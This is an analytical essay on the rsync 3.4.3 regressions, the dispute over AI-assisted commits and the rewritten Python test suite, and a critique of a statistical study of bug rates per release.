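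Release 3.4.3 added more shell tests, including nine for its security fixes. Tridgell must have opened #903 between 20 and 26 May, because GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single sequence. The last pull request in the 3.4.3 release notes is #895, and ribbons (2026) opened #920, *Run test suite in emulator as part of Android build workflow*, on 26 May. By 30 May, seanedwards was writing Python tests for *master*, the main line of development.

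The rewrite came after 3.4.3, so it can't have caused any fault in that release or let one through. The old shell tests missed those faults. Dwyer had concluded, more cautiously, that the rewrite did not seem to be the cause. Release 3.4.4 didn't contain the new suite either. Tridgell built that release from a separate stable branch to avoid importing everything from master, and checked it with a set of regression tests kept for the 3.4 series. When it released 3.4.4, the rsync project (2026) explained that the expanded suite was meant for 3.5.

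The dates show that the Python tests did not cause the regressions, but they do not rule out the rest of the AI-assisted work. At least one regression, the failure to compile on older Linux systems, came from a commit that names Claude and changed the program itself. Sibaud (2026), in *Debian, IA, vibe coding & rsync*, an article on a French free-software site, mentions the rewritten tests and then goes too far by saying that the regressions turned out not to be linked to AI.

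### How Tridgell says he did it

Tridgell described his method in a blog post after the criticism began. He designed the new suite himself and planned how to validate it. Claude did the routine writing, and he used Codex and Google's Gemini to cross-check the result. He says he reviewed every part, then ran the tests for long periods on several operating systems. This differs greatly from vibe coding, in which a person accepts AI-written code with little or no review.

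The public record supports some of this. Claude's part is well documented, since later repairs to the Python tests carry its co-author line. Codex appears elsewhere in rsync's history, in the audit that found three unguarded operations and in the review of cyphar's patch, so Tridgell was using it to check code in those weeks. But a review that finds nothing wrong leaves no trace in the commit, whether a model or a person did it, so the only evidence that Tridgell reviewed every part is his own statement.

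There is better evidence for the runs on several systems. The project already had *continuous integration*, a service that builds rsync and runs its tests automatically after each change, and 3.4.3 had extended it to OpenBSD and NetBSD. For Android, ribbons wrote a script to run the suite in an emulator, and some tests failed, partly because the script had not copied all the necessary files and partly because Android's app storage does not allow hard links. The Python tests had assumed that hard links were available, so they crashed when they should have skipped the check. Tridgell had already found the hard-link problem, and ribbons took over two of his commits, both naming Claude Opus 4.7.

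One of those commits lets two tests, hands and relative, continue without their hard links. A third, itemize, now skips itself when hard links are unavailable, because its expected output includes one. The repair is sensible, but a skipped test doesn't count as a failure, so ribbons could report that everything was "passing (or automatically skipping)". A clean result on Android therefore covers less of rsync than one on Linux.

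### The loss of an independent check

mort96 had a more serious complaint than the number of commits. Anyone who uses Claude heavily on a program, mort96 argued, should want to keep the existing tests, because they can catch its mistakes. Tridgell had let Claude rewrite them and had deleted the old ones, which mort96 called "ballsy".

The argument depends on who wrote the tests. If the same model writes a program and its tests, one misunderstanding can end up in both. rsync's shared test functions go back to Pool (2001), and other people added tests over the next two decades, long before Claude existed, so any mistakes in those tests didn't come from Claude. For example, 3.4.3 banned "..", which broke --link-dest. A programmer who believes that ".." is never safe might write a test that expects a daemon to refuse ../monday, and 3.4.3 would pass it. Someone who had rotated backups that way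 for years would have written a test that expects the daemon to accept the path.

AI agents recently translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. In the account that Willison (2026) quoted, a "crucial enabling factor" was that Bun's tests were in a third language, TypeScript, and so could be used on the new version unchanged. The developer had not expected the translation to work, but decided to merge it after a high percentage of those tests passed. Tridgell instead kept rsync in C and translated its tests.

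It is harder to check a translation in that direction. If a translated program has lost something, a good test fails. If a translated *test* has lost something, it simply passes more often. Here is an invented example, which isn't taken from rsync's suite. Suppose an old shell test copies a directory containing one file, report.txt, and compares the two directories:

`rsync -a from/ to/ && diff -r from to`

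The second command reads both copies of report.txt and fails if a single byte differs. A translator might write this in Python:

`subprocess.run(["rsync", "-a", "from/", "to/"], check=True)`

`assert filecmp.cmp("from/report.txt", "to/report.txt")`

The Python test can miss corruption that the shell test catches, although the two look the same. By default, Python's `filecmp.cmp` first compares the type, size and modification time of the two files, and if all three match, it treats the files as equal without reading them. The times normally do match, because rsync's `-a` option preserves them. If a faulty rsync wrote "totam" where the original has "total", the size and time would still be right, so the Python test would pass while the shell test failed. Adding `shallow=False` to the call would fix this, but nobody would have a reason to look, because both versions pass on a working rsync.

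Pool's functions guard against this sort of gap by comparing the directory listings and the file contents. A translator has to carry over both comparisons in every test that relies on them.

### Running both suites

The obvious reply to mort96 is that the old tests still exist. Git, which stores rsync's commits, keeps deleted files, and the 3.4.3 source download includes the shell suite. The old *README.testsuite* explains how to test an installed copy of rsync and suggests running a new suite against an old version.

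One person in the online argument ran the tests from 3.4.1 on the program from 3.4.3, and every test passed. This contradicted a circulating claim that the original tests would have caught several regressions that the "vibe-coded" ones missed. A commenter who had repeated the claim withdrew it and admitted they had never run the tests. Tridgell had also said that the old suite didn't catch the regressions, and that his manual testing hadn't covered the broken cases either.

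That is good evidence about 3.4.3, even though it comes from a single run. The old suite had the independence from Claude that mort96 wanted, and it missed every one of the faults. But the run doesn't show that the Python tests still check everything the shell tests did. Seeing both suites pass on a working rsync wouldn't show that either, as the report.txt example demonstrates. It would be more useful to compare the suites on faulty code. One could run both on old releases with known bugs, or deliberately damage the code in many small ways and count how many of the changes each suite detects. The second method, called *mutation testing*, would have been more informative for rsync than any amount of reading the new tests.

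Contributors did something similar for single faults. seanedwards wrote three tests for the --link-dest problem and confirmed that each one failed before the repair and passed after it. zv-io, who maintains rsync for a Linux distribution and doubted that Claude could deliver a complete fix, had asked for a similar test that showed the behaviour before and after the commit that caused the fault. Tridgell's own repair came with two tests. One checks that a daemon accepts ../ when the path stays inside the module, and the other checks that it refuses a path that leaves the module.

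Whoever writes them, tests like these restore some independence from the code's author, because the expected result comes from a user's complaint. The 30 April commit, which names Claude, also had a check of this sort. Its test for symlinked directories came from a separate pull request by Samuel Henrique and covered eight situations. The new code passed but then failed to compile on older systems, a problem that file-copying tests could not have revealed on a machine where it compiled.

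Cross-checking with Codex and Gemini should help in a similar way, though probably less, because models from different companies can learn the same mistake if it is common in their training text. Tridgell also tried the new suite on openrsync, the OpenBSD project's separate implementation, which has different faults for the suite to find.

The Yocto Project found that the old suite's backup test failed in about five runs out of 20 on an emulated machine, and left that test out of its package. People soon start ignoring a test that fails that often for no clear reason. The new suite had twice as many files but still had gaps. On 30 May, ten days after the release, seanedwards described one of the three new tests as the only one that tested changed files with an earlier backup in a daemon using chroot.

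### The argument over pytest

Other critics objected to the way the new tests were written. The suite doesn't use pytest, the framework most Python programmers use to find and run tests and to share setup between them, such as creating directories or starting a server. In a Mastodon thread that others shared, one critic complained that Claude had invented a testing framework in which every script redefined basic functions, including its own way of running rsync. The critic put the odds of a completely faithful translation of the shell tests close to zero, and thought pytest would have removed repetition that those tests already had.

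Readers who checked the code found the complaint about repetition exaggerated. Most tests run rsync through one common function, and a shared module, rsyncfns.py, holds most of the basic functions. Fewer than half of the tests define any functions of their own. One reader found `_run_and_capture`, a function the critic had said appeared repeatedly, in only one test, where it also saved the output to a file. Some duplicated code could still have gone into the shared module.

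People also disagreed about whether pytest suits rsync's tests. One programmer said that these tests run the whole program from outside, whereas pytest works best with small pieces of code. Another replied, correctly, that pytest handles both well. Tridgell said he had used pytest on other projects and had reasons for not using it here. Without pytest, the tests need little more than Python itself, which is an advantage for a program that people build on Solaris, Cygwin and Android. ribbons's script already had to install Python in the emulator before running anything.

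The critics had a point about maintenance, since a suite with less repetition would be easier to read and extend. But pytest only organises tests and reports their results. The programmer still decides what each test compares, so the faulty comparison of report.txt would also pass under pytest.

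## The GitHub thread and the maintainer's reply

The dispute began when Jeremiah Fieldhaven wrote on the social network Mastodon that their backup system, which used several --compare-dest options, had failed on everything but full backups as soon as it received rsync 3.4.3. Going back to 3.4.1 fixed it. Fieldhaven then looked through rsync's recent commits on GitHub. fooker's *Developer discovers rsync 3.4.3 update broke backups, finds all recent commits attributed* quotes the result: "Since 3.4.1, 36 commits by 'tridge and claude'". GitHub shows both names beside any commit with a co-author line, so these were easy to find.

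The post was fairly good evidence of a regression because it gave two version numbers and the option involved. It was poor evidence of the cause because it included no command or error message and didn't mention 3.4.2. Testing that version would have shown which of two releases to search. Few people include these details in a Mastodon post, and leaving them out would have mattered little if the post had stayed on Mastodon.

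Other people were already objecting. On 29 May, according to Sibaud, someone asked Debian to consider going back to a version from before the AI-assisted commits. Latent Space's *Rsync 3.4.3 has hundreds of Claude commits* (2026) records an item of that title on the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, on 30 May. The number can't be right, because Dwyer found only about 130 commits by anybody in the previous twelve months. The story changed in other ways as people passed it on. The headline over fooker's entry turned 36 commits into "all recent commits", and the summary at Latent Space took the news to mean that Claude's technology was going into rsync itself. (rsync contains no AI. Claude helped to write parts of it.)

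Also on 30 May, someone opened issue #929 on rsync's GitHub page, titled "Please Do Not Vibe Fuck Up This Software". It contained only a screenshot of Fieldhaven's post. By 31 May, a link to the issue had reached the top of Hacker News, with 431 points and 385 comments. *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* (2026), an analysis of the project's bug reports, reports that the GitHub thread had 329 comments in early June. Some of the comments were thoughtful, but one user posted drawings of themselves strangling the maintainer.

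Before issue #929 was opened, people had already filed nearly all the reports that led to repairs to 3.4.3, including #915, about --link-dest. Those reports described what people had run and what went wrong. Issue #929 described nothing a programmer could reproduce, so it could not lead to a repair of its own. People were still commenting on it in early June, while work on 3.4.4 continued under the other issue numbers. Tridgell kept adding commits and, as Dwyer saw it, ignored the abuse. He eventually answered on his own blog.

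### Tridgell's answer

Tridgell published "Rsync and Outrage" on the blogging site Medium in the first days of June, and Page reported on it in The Register, a technology news site, on 4 June. Lobsters, a smaller forum for programmers, had a thread under the same title. On 5 June, logicprog (2026) posted the analysis *Did Claude increase bugs in rsync?* to Hacker News, where the argument started again. RustyRussell, who disclosed that Tridgell had been a colleague and mentor, asked people to read the post before "joining a crusade".

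In the post, Tridgell defends his use of AI without reservation. As the security reports multiplied, he decided that rsync needed much stronger defences. He wanted more thorough tests, measurements of how much of the code they covered, automatic test runs on more operating systems, and deliberate searches for flaws, so that he would find at least some of them before other people did. That was a huge amount of work, so he started using several AI tools. In the passage that OSnews reproduces, he says he has "absolutely no regrets" about it, although he gathered that many people wanted him hung up by his toenails and flogged.

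The maintainer regretted the broken backups and apologised to anyone whose use of rsync had suffered. He also said he had deliberately favoured security fixes in that release, and that the changes had affected some valid but unusual uses.

This is a reasonable priority, though the protection and the fault mostly reached the same administrators. The people whose relative backup paths broke were mostly running daemons without chroot, which were also the daemons exposed to the symlink race. The release also protected users without unusual setups. According to Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.4.3 Regressions Trigger Debate Over AI-Assisted Code*, an attacker could reach two of the six flaws through an ordinary download or a logged-in connection to a daemon. Delaying the whole release until every old script worked would have left those users exposed too.

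Tridgell thought many commenters had drawn conclusions without knowing how he used the tools. He preferred review of specific changes, and he welcomed it from cyphar, who had sent code along with the criticism. He had put the core of the new test suite on the public main branch first because he thought that work was better done in the open, but after so much rage he wondered whether that had been a bad idea.

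Other parts of the post were less conciliatory. He told people who cited their doctorates while calling language models unreliable that they were out of date, because software engineering had changed dramatically within a few months. He pointed out that openrsync, the alternative some users were threatening to adopt, failed dozens of the new tests. OSnews called this childish, since openrsync had nothing to do with the faults in 3.4.3. He also described some of his critics as "foaming at the mouth". On Hacker News, JetSetIlly thought both sides had become too emotional, while lemming considered the phrase gentle for people who posted pictures of strangling the maintainer.

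### What a maintainer owes

Many of the angriest exchanges were about whether users of free software have any right to complain. Some people said that anyone who disliked the software could take the code and go. One commenter objected that giving free soup to the homeless doesn't entitle the cook to piss in it.

Commenters defended the maintainer most fully in the discussion under a comment by logicprog. rsc, the developer who had posted Go's figures on security fixes, wrote that Tridgell owed nobody anything as far as rsync was concerned. kelnos, who also maintains free software, argued that a duty to strangers has to arise from something like a sale or an agreement. rsync's users have paid nothing, and its licence, the GNU General Public License, provides the program without warranty "to the extent permitted by applicable law". Users who dislike a maintainer's methods can also *fork* the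 program, or take the source code and develop it separately. Mike McQuaid, who has worked for 17 years on Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, added that nearly all users take from a project and give nothing back.

Eufrat did not accept this. A shop that sells a toaster implicitly promises that it works, and Eufrat thought that software given away carries some expectations too. If a frustrated maintainer altered a program to delete everything on its users' computers, hardly anyone would think an "as is" licence excused it. But that example shows only that a licence can't cancel the duty not to harm people on purpose, and nobody produced any sign that Tridgell had meant to break a backup.

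jodrellblank found a better argument. Suppose a charity event needs someone to bring the drinks, and a person volunteers and then brings none. That person had no legal obligation, but everyone else stopped looking for drinks because of the offer. A maintainer's position works similarly, according to jodrellblank. While somebody holds it, other people don't start a replacement or pay for one, and companies send their fixes to the maintainer when they might have run their own version. The holder also gets some prestige and control. Someone who accepts all that can't then act surprised that people relied on them.

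tptacek replied that the comparison fails because nobody had volunteered. In tptacek's picture, a programmer leaves something on a shelf, and a stranger picks it up and decides to depend on it. That describes a great deal of free software. It fits rsync badly, because Tridgell had taken the job in public. People who read Davison's announcement of April 2024 had reason to think that someone was looking after the program.

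Users had reason to expect the maintenance promised in the announcement, and Tridgell provided it. He fixed the security holes, apologised for the regressions and released the repairs 19 days later. The announcement did not cover the tools he would use. jodrellblank's argument gives users a claim to honest notice if the maintainer stops or does the job badly, and probably to some care about breaking old scripts. A claim that he must write the code by hand needs a further argument.

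Forking the program would also be more work for users than it seems. Anyone can return to 3.4.1, but that version contains all six security holes that 3.4.3 closed. Whoever maintained a fork would have to fix them again and then deal with the same flood of reports. wolletd suggested that Tridgell should find a successor if he would rather be sailing. Another commenter, monooso, replied that Tridgell had already addressed this in his post, where he said that several developers with security experience had joined him and would be credited in the next release.

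If there is an unwritten contract, kelnos added, it also binds users, who owe the maintainer respect and a usable description of the problem. In kelnos's view, a maintainer owes nothing to people who break their side of it. That argument applies to the person who drew the strangling, but not to the users who filed #896 or #915, because they had behaved as kelnos asked.

### Reading code that someone else wrote

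fao_, on Hacker News, blamed the decline of a very stable tool on a developer who was "vibecoding" it. Tridgell denied that, saying he had reviewed everything. Some critics thought the denial made no difference, because nobody can review that much AI-written code properly. A reviewer has to understand what each change does, including in unusual cases. Understanding someone else's code can take as long as writing it. A person who uses AI to save time will therefore not spend the time that a proper review needs.

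A careful reviewer working at 300 lines an hour would need about 73 hours, or two full working weeks, to review the 22,000 lines that OSnews reported as added or removed. A retired programmer could fit that into a few weeks, so the volume alone doesn't prove that Tridgell skipped the review. But that is a tiring pace for someone who was also sorting security reports and preparing releases, and 300 lines an hour may be too fast for code where a single wrong assumption about a path can open a security hole.

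amluto thought AI-written code was also harder to read, line for line. A language model can hold far more text word for word than a person can, but it is much worse at keeping the broad picture of a project in view. It therefore writes poorly named functions without documentation, as if it could always work out later what they do. People need clear names and stable conventions because they can't reread the whole program each time. The commit that introduced rsync's guarded path operations was amluto's example.

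Tridgell replied that he had not handed over the thinking. "I'm a software engineer with 40 years experience", he wrote. He had designed the test framework himself and left the models what he called the "grunt work". This answers the simplest version of the complaint well. A reviewer who has designed a program knows what each part should do before reading it, so noticing when a part does something else is much easier than it would be in a stranger's program, read without that knowledge. bonzini, defending him, pointed out that the extra code consisted of fixes and more thorough tests, so he wasn't letting a model make random changes.

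OSnews was unimpressed by Tridgell's forty years of experience, arguing that accomplished programmers can fall for the hype about AI like anyone else. Those years also guarantee less because Davison maintained rsync for more than twenty of them, and Tridgell returned to a program that other people had changed. General skill helps a reviewer see that a line is wrong, but it helps less with knowing that some users keep last night's backup in a sibling directory and reach it through a daemon without chroot.

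The faults fit this second explanation better than the charge that he didn't read the code. The change behind the compile failures and the ban on ".." both came with written reasons, so a person could have read every line and approved them. To see that the reasons were bad, the reviewer needed to know what cyphar knew about the kernel and what some users knew about their own backups. Less code would have left more time to ask such people, though the embargo would still have limited whom Tridgell could ask.

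So the claim that nobody can review this much code well enough is too strong, but Tridgell's experience doesn't fully refute it. K. Ryabitsev, posting as Ryabitsev-Prime on the Linux kernel project's social network, thanked Tridgell for speaking up but still worried that the industry was coming to depend on companies whose models produce code that people lack the time to "fully own and understand". Ryabitsev also estimated that a $99 personal subscription cost the provider more than $2,000. If that is roughly right and prices rise to match, maintainers could have more code than they can maintain by hand and no affordable tool to help.

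### Disclosure and what it cost

Barrin92 had trusted rsync with important data because a forty-year veteran had written it. Barrin92 resented the quality of the code, but also that "a bot" had written some of it and "I wasn't even aware I was running it". The argument for disclosure rests on this kind of trust. Most users can't judge source code, so they go by what they know of the people who wrote it. If those people change how they write code, users' old reasons for trust may no longer hold, and users can't reconsider unless someone tells them about the change.

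Tridgell had disclosed his use of Claude. Each commit publicly included the words "Co-Authored-By: Claude", which is how Fieldhaven and everyone after found out. Claude Code adds this line by default, but users can switch it off. A maintainer who had switched it off would probably have received a few ordinary bug reports in May, and #929 would not have been opened. Other maintainers who followed the dispute could easily conclude that leaving the line in is a mistake.

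That is a serious drawback, because the co-author line also helped both critics and defenders. mort96 used it to correct the claim that Claude had worked only on tests, and anyone could check the commits on Tiberium's list against it. Without co-author lines, the sheer number of changes could still have led people to suspect that AI had damaged rsync, and that suspicion would have been much harder to test.

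But the co-author line is a poor way to inform the people Barrin92 had in mind, because most of them get rsync from their operating system's package collection and never look at its commits. The line is also easy to misread, as Barrin92's complaint showed. The complaint was about the memory change, whose commit names Claude. cthalupa replied that Tridgell had written that code himself, and linked to a comment in issue #959 as proof. If cthalupa is right, a reader who took the line at face value blamed Claude for Tridgell's decision.

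A sentence or two in the release notes would have served better, saying, for instance, that Tridgell had used Claude on the changes to path handling, had reviewed the result himself, and would like reports from anyone running a daemon without chroot. "Rsync and Outrage" gave much of that information about the tests, but only after people had settled on their own explanation. Eufrat, who sympathised with the workload, blamed the trouble mainly on Tridgell's failure to explain the urgency of the release when he made it, which "let the mob make up their own story".

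rossjudson doubted that any announcement would have helped, because no amount of correct communication calms a mob. That is probably true of the people who came to #929 to be angry about AI, and an announcement might even have brought them sooner. Barrin92's complaint was different, since an announcement would have met a large part of it.

On Lobsters, boramalper asked whether someone could chart the regressions after each rsync release to see if they had really gone up. bitshift also wanted to see the chart, but admitted that they wouldn't learn everything from it. Anyone drawing the chart would also need to know which releases Claude had worked on, and would have to rely on the co-author lines for that.

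## The June 2026 count of bugs per commit

Alexis Purslane, who posts on Hacker News as logicprog, drew the chart that boramalper had asked for and published it on 5 June. *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* covers 37 releases, from 2.4.6 to 3.4.3. Only the last two, 3.4.2 and 3.4.3, contain commits that name Claude. Purslane asked whether those two had more bugs for their size than the 35 releases before them, and concluded that they did not stand out.

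### Counting bugs and commits

Purslane collected bug reports from rsync's GitHub issues, its Bugzilla (another bug tracker) and its mailing list. A script picked out mailing list messages whose subject lines looked like bug reports and checked them against the project's issue tracking.

The count includes complaints made elsewhere only if somebody also sent them to rsync. This applies to Fieldhaven's Mastodon post and to what McGinty (2022), in *[rsync] Latest CVE-2022-29154 patch seems to cause other bugs*, told Arch Linux about that year's security patch.

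To count the commits in each release, Purslane sorted every commit on rsync's main branch by date and assigned each one to the next release. Commits made for trial versions count toward the full release that followed, so every commit belongs to exactly one release. Bugs are harder to assign. For Bugzilla entries, Purslane used the field that records the version in which the user found the bug. For GitHub issues and mailing-list messages, Purslane used the newest release on the day of the report.

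The measure is then

bugs per 10 commits = (bugs ÷ commits) × 10

For the two Claude releases it gives:

- 3.4.2: 4 bugs in 50 commits, or 0.80
- 3.4.3: 23 bugs in 34 commits, or 6.76

Nine of the 50 commits in 3.4.2 (18%) and 28 of the 34 in 3.4.3 (82%) name Claude as a co-author. Purslane uses these counts only to decide which releases to treat as Claude's, so the formula gives both releases the same weight.

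Not every one of those lines means that Claude wrote the change. Readers in the Hacker News discussion of *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* quoted Tridgell's comment on the memory change in 3.4.2: "It was written by me." He explained that he had asked Claude to tidy up a series of commits, and it put its name on the ones it modified. His comment supports what cthalupa had said.

Purslane divided the number of bugs by the number of commits because a release with more changes will normally have more bugs, whoever wrote the changes. Purslane acknowledged that the analysis did not account for how difficult the commits were, how many were security fixes, or how serious the bugs were, but argued that the critics' accusation was just as crude, so "a blunt instrument is the fairest response". On Hacker News, geraneum asked why a bad criticism should make a bad measure acceptable.

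### Half the average, twice the median

The two Claude releases average 3.78 bugs per 10 commits, compared with 7.59 for the 35 earlier ones. Purslane said two releases were too few to show that Claude had halved the bug rate, but thought the data did show that the direction was "not harmful".

Whether the Claude releases have a higher or lower rate than the earlier ones depends on the kind of average. One earlier release, 3.4.1, has a rate of 113.33 bugs per 10 commits, more than five times the next highest. Without it, the average for the earlier releases falls from 7.59 to 4.48. The median of all 35 earlier releases is only 1.67, less than half the average for the Claude releases. Dividing total bugs by total commits gives 2.05 per 10 commits for the earlier releases (1,331 bugs in 6,490 commits) and 3.21 for the Claude releases (27 in 84).

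The result also depends on which earlier releases are included. Releases numbered 3.x have much higher rates than the 2.x series, which averages 2.04 bugs per 10 commits. Together, the earlier 3.x releases had 3.71, slightly more than the Claude releases. None of these comparisons is obviously the right one, so the claim that the average favours Claude is weak.

### The permutation test by hand

Purslane's main evidence is a permutation test, which does not depend on how far 3.4.1 is above the other releases. If Claude made no difference, 3.4.2 and 3.4.3 should look like any two releases picked at random from rsync's history. The test checks every pair of earlier releases and counts how many pairs average at least 3.78.

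There are 35 × 34 ÷ 2 = 595 pairs. For a pair to average 3.78, its two rates must add up to about 7.56, and the count can be done by hand from Purslane's table:

1. Nine earlier releases have a rate above 7.56 on their own. The lowest of them is 3.1.2, at 9.65. Any pair that includes one of these nine qualifies, however good the other release is.
2. Pairing each of the nine with each of the other 26 gives 234 pairs. Pairing the nine among themselves gives 36 more, for a total of 270.
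3. Among the other 26, the highest rates are 4.00 (release 3.0.3), 3.93 (3.2.6) and 3.45 (3.2.2). The first two add up to 7.93, which is enough. The first and third add up to 7.45, which isn't. That makes one more pair.

So 271 of the 595 pairs, or 46 percent, look at least as bad as the two Claude releases. This share is the *p-value*, written as 0.46. By convention, researchers take a difference seriously when the p-value is below 0.05. With just two Claude releases, though, only an enormous increase could have produced a value that low.

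Averaging also lets the low rate for 3.4.2 offset the higher rate for 3.4.3, the release people complained about. On its own, 3.4.3 has a higher rate than 26 of the 35 earlier releases, which is worse than usual but not rare.

Purslane also stressed that both releases fell inside the middle half of the historical range, which runs from 0.65 to 6.82. Release 3.4.3 barely did, at 6.76, and one more bug would have raised its rate to 7.06. Its rank is much less sensitive to small changes in the bug count, because no earlier release has a rate between 4.00 and 9.65. It would have needed 33 bugs, ten more than it had, to overtake another release.

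The test gives a release from 2001 the same weight as one from 2024, which would be a mistake if rsync's bug rate had drifted over the years. Purslane checked for drift with a *runs test*, which marks each earlier release as above or below the median and counts the unbroken stretches of each kind. A random order would produce about 18.5 stretches on average, and there were 14. Fewer stretches mean that similar releases cluster together, but a result like this is common enough by chance (p = 0.12) that it is only weak evidence of drift. If the rate did drift, the fairest comparison would be with the earlier 3.x releases. Of their 171 possible pairs, 117 (68 percent) average at least 3.78, so the Claude releases look even more ordinary in that comparison.

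### The later versions

Purslane changed the page several times on the day it came out, and some of the changes were only to the writing. The AI model GLM 5.1 had written the scripts and most of the original text, but Purslane rewrote the text by hand because so many Hacker News readers objected to it. Purslane, not the model, chose the data and tests, with advice from a spouse who has a master's degree in statistics.

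In the Hacker News thread on *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?*, faitswulff pointed out that the measure gave a mislabelled button the same weight as a crash. Purslane then had a language model grade the severity of about 2,000 bug reports by a fixed set of rules. At first Purslane used the grades only to throw out reports that did not describe bugs. A reader, KronisLV, quoted that version's rate for 3.4.3 as 5.00, which is what 17 bugs in 34 commits would give. If those were the counts, six of the original 23 reports were not about bugs.

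Purslane then converted each grade to a number from 0 to 1 and added up those numbers instead of counting bugs. AI Beat (2026) describes this version, the latest that anyone has summarised. AI Productivity's *The Data on Claude and rsync Bugs* gives the original rates but includes a test that Purslane added later. The table shows which figures come from the same version.

| Version | Measure | 3.4.2 | 3.4.3 | p-values |
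|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | Bugs per 10 commits | 0.80 | 6.76 | Permutation 0.46, runs 0.12 |
| As summarised by AI Productivity | Bugs per 10 commits | 0.80 | 6.76 | Permutation 0.46, Fisher 0.74 |
| As quoted by KronisLV | Bugs per 10 commits, without the reports that were not bugs | Not quoted | 5.00 | Not quoted |
| As summarised by AI Beat | Severity per 10 commits | 0 | 77th percentile | Permutation 0.46, Fisher 0.74, runs 0.06 |

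The added test, *Fisher's exact test*, checks whether the Claude releases are more likely than the others to lie above the historical median. One of the two Claude releases does, as do 17 of the 35 earlier releases. If two of the 37 releases were picked at random, the chance that at least one would be above the median is 1 − (19 × 18) ÷ (37 × 36), or 74 percent. (The median severity per 10 commits in the last version is also 0.74, by coincidence.) Purslane first called this result "a decisive no" to the idea that Claude's releases were buggier, but softened the wording after a commenter, runarberg, objected that there was too little data to decide.

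AI Beat gives the number of releases Purslane studied as 36 and AI Productivity gives it as 46, but both are probably mistakes. The average of 7.59 in AI Productivity is for the 35 earlier releases in the first version. In the last version, the 77th percentile fits a release that scores worse than 27 of 35 others. The 74 percent from Fisher's test also requires 35 earlier releases, since 34 would have given 76 percent.

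Weighting bugs by severity moved both Claude releases out of the middle half. 3.4.2 dropped to the bottom with a score of zero, and 3.4.3 rose from the 74th percentile to the 77th. The permutation test's p-value stayed at 0.46. The weighting answers part of faitswulff's objection, but a sum of grades can still hide a serious fault, since ten bugs graded 0.1 count as much as one graded 1. AEVL, another reader, suggested counting only bugs graded at least 90 out of 100, which would have come closer to what people with broken backups were complaining about.

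Cung's *Claude Helped Maintain rsync* reports the opposite result, saying that bug density rose after Claude's arrival and that the increase is "statistically significant". The article describes Purslane's analysis, including the severity weights and the permutation test, but gives no p-value. Every known version of the analysis has a p-value of about 0.46 for that test, so the article is wrong to call the increase significant. Cung may have read that the releases fell outside the middle half of past releases and taken this to mean outside the whole historical range. If so, Cung counted 3.4.2 as evidence against Claude, when it fell outside the middle half because it had no bugs.

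### Whose bugs are they?

Cung also wrote, incorrectly, that nobody had found holes in the method. A Hacker News commenter called aesthesia had found a large flaw on the day Purslane published the method. Purslane assigned most recent reports to the newest release at the time, which is why 3.4.1 looks so bad.

Users had only one day to report faults in 3.4.0 before their reports began to count against its repair release, 3.4.1. That release then stayed the newest for 468 days, and nearly everything reported on GitHub or the mailing list in that time counted against it, including bugs that had been in rsync for years. It ended up with 102 bugs for only nine commits. Version 3.4.0, which had introduced the faults that 3.4.1 fixed, had six bugs for 60 commits, a better rate than about two thirds of rsync's history.

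Purslane emphasized that 3.4.1 was the worst release in the project's history and contained no commits by Claude, yet nobody had sent the maintainer drawings of a strangling over it. Purslane took this as evidence of a double standard. There may well have been one, but the figure of 113.33 can't show it. The figure was high mainly because 3.4.1 remained the current release for a long time, which gave people no reason to be angry.

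Treating 3.4.0 and 3.4.1 as one release is fairer. Together they have 108 bugs in 69 commits, or about 15.7 per 10. That is still the fourth-highest rate in the list, but it is no longer an extreme outlier, and the average for the earlier releases falls from 7.59 to 4.91. The correction removes the most striking number on the page but barely changes its main result, the permutation test. Of the 561 pairs there are now, 262, or 47 percent, average at least 3.78.

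aesthesia had also wondered whether 3.4.1 might contain AI-written commits without a co-author line. Purslane replied that nothing suggested this, and that moving the bugs back to 3.4.0 would only require the secret use of AI to have begun even earlier. aesthesia looked at the commit history and agreed that it was unlikely, since there were few commits of any kind until the large batches with Claude's name in 2026. Purslane's reply disposed of that suspicion, but it did not deal with the bugs assigned to the wrong release.

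The same rule distorts the figures for the Claude releases. The memory change came out in 3.4.2, but #959, the report that led Tridgell to undo it, arrived after 3.4.3 had replaced that release, so Purslane's rule counts the report against 3.4.3. As a result, 3.4.2 could score zero in the last version despite containing the memory change, and some of the faults counted against 3.4.3 were older than that release.

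### Sixteen days

aesthesia's other objection was that recent releases had had less time to collect bugs. When Purslane published the count, 3.4.3 had been out for 16 days. Dividing by days instead of commits makes it look much worse.

| Release | Days as the newest release | Bugs | Bugs per day | Bugs per 10 commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4.0 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 3.4.1 | 468 | 102 | 0.22 | 113.33 |
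| 3.4.2 | 22 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 3.4.3 | 16, up to the count | 23 | 1.4 | 6.76 |

By this measure, bugs were reported more than six times as fast for 3.4.3 as for 3.4.1. But people report bugs most quickly just after a release, when they install it and something stops working. Version 3.4.0, for example, received six reports in the one day it was the current release. The figure for 3.4.1 includes more than a year in which most users had already found the bugs that affected them.

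Publicity also distorts the daily figure. From 30 May, hundreds of people who had never thought about rsync's code were reading it and trying it out. A commenter on issue #929, whom skeledrew quoted on Hacker News, noted that some of the new reports concerned old bugs, found because rsync "suddenly had more eyes on it". GitHub's numbering gives only a rough idea of the effect, because it includes pull requests. It went from #895 to #929 between 20 and 30 May, or about three and a half new items a day, and had reached at least #959 by 5 June, or about five a day. But publicity can't account for most of the confirmed regressions, because they were reported before #929.

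The best comparison would use the first 16 days of every release. This is possible because the reports have dates, though 3.4.0 would still have only one day. Purslane had dismissed "just wait" on the page as an appeal to an unknowable future, but told aesthesia that the point about time was fair and offered to publish figures on how long bugs usually take to appear.

However, waiting would not have changed this count much. Tridgell released 3.4.4 on 8 June, and from then on new GitHub reports counted against that release, even if 3.4.3 had caused the fault. At 1.4 bugs a day, 3.4.3 would have gained about four more in the three days before that release, which would have raised its rate to 7.9 without changing its place in the ranking.

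The count doesn't show which release introduced each bug. Finding that out means running the failing command on older versions until it works, which is a lot of effort for more than a thousand reports. For 3.4.3, the next release's changelog gives some of this information. It credits ten reports of faults that seem to have begun with 3.4.3, which would be 2.9 per 10 commits, but nobody has an equivalent figure for earlier releases to compare it with.

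### What a commit measures

A commit can correct a spelling mistake or add a defence for eleven file operations, and developers differ in how they divide up their work. If Tridgell had made the same changes to 3.4.3 in 17 commits, users would have received the same program, but its rate would have been 13.5. With 68 commits, the rate would have been 3.4.

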